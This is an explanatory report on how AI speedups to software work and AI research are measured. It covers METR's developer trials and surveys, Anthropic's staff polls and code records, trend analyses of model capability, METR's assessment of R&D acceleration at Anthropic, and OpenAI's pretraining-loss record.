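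METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure:

1. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into tasks of an hour or two.
2. They estimated how long each task would take them, both normally and without AI.
3. METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task.
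4. They recorded their screens while they worked and reported how long each task took. After a task with AI, they also estimated how much time it had saved them.

METR then compared the actual times with estimates the developers had made before they knew whether they could use AI. A habit of underestimating tasks should therefore affect the tasks with and without AI equally. When allowed AI, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

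Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces METR's main results. The last column below converts them to coding uplift.

| | Change in completion time with AI | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25 |
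| METR's measurement | 19% longer | 0.84 |

Even after finishing the work, the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

Everyone knew which tasks allowed AI, which could have affected how people worked. METR also examined 20 features of the experiment that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' quality standards and the developers' limited practice with AI tools. It could not completely rule out that the design had influenced the result, but the slowdown persisted across its analyses.

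The trial is much weaker evidence about people working on unfamiliar code. METR's time-horizon research found that newcomers to a project work far more slowly than its maintainers, so newcomers probably have much more to gain from AI. The trial also used tools from early 2025, which are long out of date. Its more lasting result is that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, which matters for every later survey.

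### Why the follow-up understated the speedup

METR repeated the trial with newer tools in late 2025. The raw results, published in February 2026, showed a coding uplift of about 1.04 to 1.2, so a task that takes an hour without AI would take 50 to 58 minutes with it. METR thinks the true figure was probably higher, because some developers refused to take part and others kept certain tasks out of the trial. Both groups expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk doing it without AI.

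Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes five of them four times faster and the other five only 1.1 times faster. All ten would take about 11.6 hours with AI instead of 20, an uplift of 1.7. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up most, METR can observe only the 1.1 uplift on the others.

Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. Better AI makes this kind of trial harder to run, since people lose more by working without it.

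METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Seven of METR's technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of their January 2026 work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time its staff spent.

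The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true uplift, which it expects to be substantially lower. The transcripts cover only work people chose to give to Claude Code, and they may include tasks no one would have bothered to do by hand. The follow-up trial, by contrast, left out some of the tasks on which AI helped most.

### Value and speed in METR's 2026 survey

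Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much AI had increased the value of their work and how much it had sped them up, because the two can differ greatly.

METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week building a website with AI. In a 40-hour week, that is four hours. If building it without AI would have taken 30 times as long, the whole week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, a speedup of 3.9x. But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on a website, and if the site is of little use, the week was hardly more valuable than an ordinary one.

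Value is closer than speed to labour uplift. It is also harder to estimate, so METR asked about it in three ways:

- how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's
- how many people just like the respondent, but without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

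The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x, while the median speedup was 3x. METR expected the questions about months and fractions to give equivalent answers, since someone who would need two months should also say half the value would remain. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that many people have no firm figure in mind.

For one of the value questions, METR also asked about past and future uplift. The median respondent put it at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027, so respondents expected slower growth in the coming year than they reported for the past one. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, and the 1.3x figure is close to the speedup that developers in that trial wrongly believed they had. The two groups did different work, so the survey answer could still be right, but it also relies on self-assessment.

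METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth, though they may have overcorrected or had work less suited to AI. If METR's main suspicion is right, thinking harder about the question might lower other people's estimates too.

A closer look at the highest answers supports this. Seven people claimed gains in value of at least 10x on two or more questions. METR inspected public work by two of them and was confident that they had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that didn't match METR's sense of what agents can do. One apparently did have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity more than the value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

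The sample was also far from random. METR found people through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. METR recommends that AI companies run similar surveys with questions about value, and that they ask managers and productivity researchers as well as asking people about their own work.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

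Anthropic has published staff estimates for a series of models. The typical answer rose from about 1.25x in September 2025 to about 12x in October 2026, but the company changed both the question and the people it asked. The table lists the figures from its staff surveys and system cards (the reports it publishes on new models), ending with the informal polls of October 2026.

| Date and model | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
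|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Claude models in use then | 132 engineers and researchers | How much Claude raised their own productivity | about 1.5x |
| September 2025, Sonnet 4.5 | 7 researchers, 6 of whom gave a number | Their overall productivity boost after several weeks of use | median 1.25x |
| November 2025, apparently Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Their own productivity uplift | median 2x, mean over 3x |
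| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 20 staff | How much more productive the model made them | median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| March 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 staff from research teams | Output compared with having no AI, on projects they would have done anyway | about 4x |
| Mid-2026, Mythos 5 | Staff using the model | Their own productivity gain | about 6x |
| October 2026, best internal model | Staff using the model, in informal Slack polls | Productivity at their own work compared with having no AI | about 12x |

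Anthropic combined its August survey with 53 detailed interviews and usage data (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). Staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done (HotNews.ro, *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*). This could affect the later surveys too, because people who count the time such tasks would have taken by hand overstate how much AI has helped with the work that matters most.

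The next three surveys were tiny. The six estimates for Sonnet 4.5 were gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median was 1.25x, but the highest estimate raised the mean to 1.38x. *wunan's shortform* gives a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x among power users, figures that seem to be for Opus 4.5, and wunan suspects that people inflated their estimates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the same median for Opus 4.6, with a mean of 2.5x. If wunan's figures are for Opus 4.5, the mean fell although the model had improved, but differences of this size could easily come from who happened to answer.

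Anthropic also asked in these surveys whether a model could replace a junior researcher, a question tied to its safety thresholds. None of the seven respondents who tried Sonnet 4.5 thought it could. Todd reports that four people gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its tools, while no one had thought this possible for Opus 4.6.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an internal survey as part of its argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate AI speedups. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer, in a survey of fewer than 20 people.

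METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI R&D before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on its evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field, suggested that the model could not do so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had published only a summary of the survey's results.

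The poll on Mythos Preview was larger and had a better question. Anthropic wanted staff to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should exclude dashboards and other extras that exist only because AI made them easy to make. METR nevertheless suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including such extras. Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4x, because many respondents may not have considered possible biases or the details of the question.

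Anthropic calls the 4x figure the median, while Todd calls it the geometric mean. Todd calculates that the increase since February is equivalent to about 16-fold growth a year, but is sceptical of the absolute numbers because the heaviest AI users were more likely to respond.

METR learned of the October polls while investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that staff using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) instead reports answers of up to 12x, which would make 12 the maximum rather than the average.

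According to Infobae, METR judged these polls to be very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person is not the same as speeding up a company. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress but "challenging to interpret". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily compare the polls with better data.

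### What eight times as much code implies

Records of merged code avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Output per engineer had been steady from 2021 to 2024, so the rise does not continue an earlier trend.

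Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa tried to work out how much of it translates into research. His simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, which METR's timelines model also uses:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is a researcher's total output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. Kwa assumes β is one half. A researcher who works 40 hours a week would then have spent 20 hours coding and 20 on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI raises code output eightfold and the other work stays the same, total output rises by:

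8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Kwa therefore infers a labour uplift of 2.83, even if AI helps only with code. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.22.

This is higher than a simple time calculation would give. If the researcher kept doing the same mix of work and coding became eight times faster, a 40-hour week would shrink to 22.5 hours, an uplift of 1.78. But then the amount of code would also rise only 1.78-fold. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double both, by Amdahl's law. So an eightfold rise in code means that either the mix has changed or people are producing a lot of code that research doesn't need.

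Kwa also tried a more general model, which can vary how easily code replaces other kinds of work. The higher the elasticity of substitution, σ, the better extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

| σ | Coding uplift needed for eight times the code | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

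The labour uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel out. When σ is low, other work becomes the bottleneck and researchers move their time to it. They can then produce eight times as much code only if coding has become enormously faster, which also frees a lot of time. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough. The cancellation is partly luck, since it works best when code output rises to about 7.4 times its original level.

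The model still treats every line of code as equally useful. When Kwa instead assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. He then considered three reasons it might be even lower.

AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was available. A middle estimate of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the labour uplift to about 2. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful. One example at METR was redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Finally, researchers may spend too much time coding because AI has made it more fun.

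In reply to the first concern, Kwa notes that code output at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and he doesn't think the newer models are much wordier, so he argues that long-winded code can't explain most of the later rise. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the additional code was useful for research. The total also includes code for Anthropic's products and code from anyone at the company who has contributed within the past year, whether or not they do research.

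Kwa's best estimate is a labour uplift of about 2.5. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, considers a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. In Kwa's basic formula, that gives an uplift of 1.6.

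Kwa and Rush disagree about whether people would produce so much extra code if it were not useful. Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so large amounts of new code must have considerable value. Rush finds it easier to believe that researchers don't. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by sampling old and new code and checking how much of each a research project needed.

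### What a true fourfold uplift would mean

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asked what else would have to be true if the 4x figure were right, rather than how people had arrived at it.

He starts with a strict definition of labour uplift. An uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which it had no AI but every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. A person who would need four times as long to repeat last week's tasks without AI could truthfully report a 4x speedup without meeting this standard, because some of those tasks might hardly matter.

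Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that Mythos Preview met the stricter standard. His rough, low-confidence guess is a labour uplift of 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He believes Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

If he learned that the true figure was 4, he would bring his forecasts forward, moving his median for the Automated Coder from four years away to 1.3 years. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a lab would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He would change his forecasts mainly because today's models would be much closer to full automation than he had thought, and less because he would expect faster progress afterwards.

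A 4x uplift would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements. Greenblatt estimates that it would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration. But Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was well short of a doubling, and that reaching one through greater productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x if that uplift was 4x. Greenblatt estimates that a doubling would take about 5.3x, and he understands that the AI Futures Project's model would put the figure at around 8x.

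Anthropic may have a very different theory of how labour affects progress, in which case Greenblatt wants the company to publish it or show it to outside reviewers. Alternatively, its 4x figure might not measure labour uplift. He suspects that such a survey may mostly capture a general impression of how useful the model is, which would explain how Anthropic could report both a huge productivity gain and a modest effect on progress.

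His criticism applied to the original system card, which contained little about the wording of the question or how long people had spent answering it. Anthropic later explained the question and published more details with its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. For future surveys, Greenblatt would rather question a few employees who understand the different definitions of uplift than a representative sample of people who may not. METR suggested asking managers for a similar reason, though managers might also have an incentive to believe that the company's spending on AI is worthwhile.

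### What the instruments measure and how much of the rise is real

The highest and lowest figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because they describe different kinds of uplift and different sets of tasks.

| Instrument | What it measures | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trials | Coding uplift on tasks developers are willing to do without AI | Too low when developers withhold tasks that suit AI |
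| METR's transcript analysis | Time saved on tasks people give to a coding agent | Too high as an estimate of uplift over all work |
| METR's question about speed | Perceived time saved on current tasks | Too high as an estimate of labour uplift |
| METR's questions about value | Perceived labour uplift | Probably too high, since people may overrate their own gains |
| Anthropic's staff polls | Perceived productivity, with a definition that varies | Probably too high as an estimate of labour uplift |
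| Anthropic's code records | Quantity of code per contributor | Too high if AI code is wordier or less useful |
| Kwa's calculation | Labour uplift from help with code | Too high if the extra code has little value, too low if AI also helps with other work |

Reporting bias can explain high productivity estimates more easily than rising ones, because it creates a false increase only if the exaggeration grows. If Anthropic's staff always overestimated their productivity by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, every figure would be too high but the growth between them would be correct.

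As AI improves, people can use it for more tasks that they would never have done by hand, which widens the gap between how much it speeds up their tasks and how much value it adds. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years. The fixes greatly reduced a class of errors, but Anthropic cites them as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done. People who have hardly coded without AI for months may also find it harder to estimate how long their work would take by hand.

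By a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale, growing bias could account for about 6% to 80% of the rise in uplift reported at Anthropic between September 2025 and March 2026. The typical answer rose 3.2-fold over that period, from 1.25x to 4x. The calculation assumes that the true labour uplift in March 2026 was between Greenblatt's 1.55 and Kwa's 2.5. If the September answers were accurate, the real increase was 1.2- to 2-fold. If they were inflated by a factor of 1.5, the true uplift started at about 0.84 and rose 1.8- to 3-fold.

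The October figure is probably too high as well. By Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 12 would make AI progress nearly three times as fast. METR's best estimate was that progress at Anthropic had sped up about twofold, partly from causes other than AI, although METR would not have been surprised by a threefold speedup. Doubling the speed of progress would require a labour uplift of only about 5.3, so the October poll may have overstated the uplift by a factor of two or more. But by the same reasoning, the March poll had already overstated it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. If both polls exaggerated by about the same factor, much of the threefold increase between them was real.

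## Measuring acceleration inside a lab

Surveys and code counts measure the inputs to AI research. Evaluators can also measure its output by checking whether a lab's models are improving faster than they used to. This approach doesn't require anyone to guess how they would have worked without AI, but it can't by itself show whether AI caused a speedup.

### How to find a bend

An evaluator first puts all of a lab's models on one capability scale, commonly the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the ECI, Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same set of results, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

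The next step is to plot the scores against time and ask whether one straight line fits them, or whether a line that bends fits better. A simple bent line is:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

Here b is the old slope, t₀ is the date of the bend and c is the slope added after it. The acceleration is (b + c)/b. If a lab's models gained 12 points a year before the bend and 22.8 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9. This result depends heavily on the old slope. If the models had been gaining 16.3 points a year before the bend, the same progress after it would be an acceleration of only 1.4.

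Epoch AI applied this kind of test to the best public models and found a 90% acceleration in ECI scores in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. In another analysis, Epoch AI used an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best, showing no acceleration, possibly because labs had not trained their models much for such restricted conditions.

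Progress on ECI nearly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI could do little AI research, so a faster trend alone does not show that AI is speeding up that research. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and to the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

Individual models are also hard to place precisely. In Epoch AI's published data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. The best score rose by roughly 17 points a year between mid-2024 and late 2025, so an interval that wide covers about six months of progress.

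### The Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 AECI points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. The title of Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of the jump, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, implies that the model arrived at least six months ahead of the trend, which puts Anthropic's usual pace at about one point a month.

The jump could have come from one unusually large training run. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to Capybara, a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic used more compute for it than the usual growth would predict, the run brought forward some of the progress that later models would have made. Forecasting AI Futures guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that the run took about 10²⁷ operations, which is roughly on the industry's long-run trend but could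 be above Anthropic's own. Anthropic might also have trained the model harder for its internal benchmarks, which would raise AECI more than an outsider's index. The company credited the gains to human research.

A single jump can look like a huge acceleration at first. Suppose the trend is one point a month, and a new model, released two months after the last, scores 5.8 points above the trend line. The lab has gained 7.8 points in two months, nearly four times the usual rate. If later models then improve at the old rate from the new level, the average since the jump began falls to about 1.5 times the old rate after a year and 1.2 times after two. If the large training run only brought forward progress that would have come later, subsequent models return to the old trend line and the acceleration disappears. Only results from later models can distinguish these cases, and as of autumn 2026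 the most informative models were still internal to Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their conclusions on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

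METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The list of what METR could see, which Zvi reproduces, includes benchmark scores for internal models, compute figures for different kinds of training, headcount, records of efficiency gains, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed key staff about fifteen times, on topics agreed in advance, which excluded especially sensitive matters. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

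Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data, running analyses and commenting on the results. METR thought these two knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help made the work better informed, but METR depended on the company it was assessing for much of its evidence.

The main result is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate. The estimate includes three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

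| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with newer internal models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

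Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes the newer models. Zvi acknowledges that the results from public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate. In the illustration above, a step of that size makes a year's progress look 1.5 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's interval. The newer models make a one-off jump much less likely, but nobody outside the company can test them.

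The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analyst's choices, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The figure of 1.4 for all developers' models raises a more specific doubt about the acceleration, and METR offers two possible explanations for that figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its models' acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including those competitors could hide part of a real acceleration.

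METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is less certain that progress on broader, vaguer tasks has sped up as much. AECI focuses on work that is easy to check, which current training methods also improve most. The agents that wrote rejected papers for Kirgis and colleagues had no trouble with the engineering, so progress on AECI could speed up without fixing the agents' main weaknesses.

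The estimate may also be too low. METR notes that some growth rates had recently risen again, and that AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. A straight line fitted to a whole year would also understate the latest speed if progress was still accelerating at the end of that year.

### Why METR attributes most of it to AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. This is a judgement based on comparing possible causes, not the result of an experiment or a statistical fit.

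METR had reason to expect no large acceleration because of diminishing returns and the need for compute. For progress to double in speed, another research input would have to grow remarkably fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training runs kept getting larger, but they were also growing before October 2025, so the old slope already includes that effect and only faster growth could have steepened the line. This is METR's best evidence that a few oversized runs don't explain the whole year.

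Hiring is harder to dismiss. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions it as another possible cause and reports that METR's team did not fully agree on the explanation. As with compute, steady growth in staff would not explain an acceleration. If Anthropic had already been tripling its researchers every year, as Lifland supposed, the old trend would include the effect of that growth. Anthropic would need to have hired even faster or made better use of the people it had.

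Discoveries by human researchers are another possible cause. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. The 80% therefore applies to the speed of progress in October 2026, not to the whole extra year of progress Anthropic had made by then. If AI's share had risen steadily from, say, 20% to 80%, AI would account for only about half of that extra year.

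The interviews and staff surveys gave METR some direct support for crediting AI. Staff described AI as an assistant that speeds up people's work. Xataka reports that AI was not yet contributing autonomously to the most crucial parts of training. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

A rough calculation converts METR's guess into the acceleration attributable to AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI then speeds up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.67. The factor would be 1.2 for an overall acceleration of 1.3, and 2.1 for an overall acceleration of 3.

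If AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, we can use the formula for overall acceleration to convert this factor of 1.67 into an AI R&D progress multiplier. The multiplier is about 2.3 if software accounts for half of ordinary progress, and about 2.1 if software accounts for 63%.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with most estimates of labour uplift. In Kwa's timelines model, a multiplier of 2.1 to 2.3 would require a labour uplift of about 8 to 11, even with the highest exponent for labour. Greenblatt's estimates are less demanding. They imply that a factor of 1.67 would require an uplift of a little under 4, but he had put the uplift from Mythos Preview at only 1.55.

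Anthropic's AI may have become much more useful between April and October. Or extra labour may speed up research more than Kwa's model assumes, perhaps because AI lets people work faster instead of only adding workers. If neither is true, METR has credited AI with too much of the acceleration. The breakdown of progress by cause would help settle this, but Anthropic removed it from the public report.

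### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi quotes METR as having submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to Xataka, the missing material includes:

- estimates of acceleration in training
- the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms
- forecasts for future models
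- analysis of several possible bottlenecks

Anthropic told METR that it intended the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but he thought publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show competitors how to achieve it and so increase the risks that worried METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

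The safety reason is plausible, because a list of the methods that sped up training would be valuable to any lab. The reason applies less clearly to a rough split between compute, data and algorithms, although a competitor could use even that to decide where to invest. The same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

METR was allowed to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say that they depended on redacted evidence. Zvi infers that the public case, built around AECI, is weaker than the one METR saw. He may be right, but METR did not describe the redacted evidence as decisive. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

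The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the following 12 months, and it concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and readers cannot see what changed its mind.

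### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic had published a lower estimate in its August 2026 risk report, where it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered all the improvement in its models.

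METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate of acceleration in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

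No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. But 2 is the number in Anthropic's threshold, so a reader of the public report would conclude that the company was still some way short of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

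The August estimate and the AECI slope also measure different things. Anthropic's estimate compares its research with the same research done without AI. The AECI slope compares the progress of Anthropic's models with their own past progress, whatever the cause. If METR is right about both the twofold acceleration and the 80%, progress in October was about 1.67 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That would be consistent with Anthropic's claim to be below 2 on its own measure. But Anthropic's threshold uses the change over time, and AI need not have caused all of that change.

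In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not speak for the project, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed (quoted by Zvi).

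Her reading fits METR's central estimates but not its whole range, since an acceleration of 1.3 or 1.5 times would fall well short of a doubling. Anthropic's policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to still faster progress, and METR was not confident about the bottlenecks that would determine whether it does.

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but it was hard to say exactly how much. On 5 November he promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's own analysis of its speed, its position on the threshold and new safety and security measures. His statement did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

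### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of data. Developers add other skills afterwards, for instance with reinforcement learning.

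The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the test and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI uses its own internal code as the test, and keeps it out of the training data. If its figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to these typical probabilities (geometric means):

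| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The published values are consistent with this. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Loss fell from 0.99 to about 0.91 over the first four years, or about 0.02 a year. Seven times that rate is about 0.14 a year, and most of the later fall, from 0.91 to 0.76, took place in 2026.

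Such a bend is surprising because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. They describe loss approximately as:

L = E + A/C^α

C is training compute, E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and A and α are constants fitted to past results. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above E, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose E is 0.5, the loss is 0.9, and each year's growth in compute removes a tenth of the loss above E. Loss falls by 0.04 in the first year and 0.036 in the second. For the yearly drop to get larger, compute must grow faster or the lab must find better algorithms or data.

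A factor of seven does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster. Loss has no fixed relation to useful ability, and OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains as loss approaches its unknown floor. The old rate was also low partly because the company's progress came from reasoning models, which made AI far more capable from late 2024 onwards, but reasoning does not lower pretraining loss. The best ECI scores therefore began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss barely changed until 2026.

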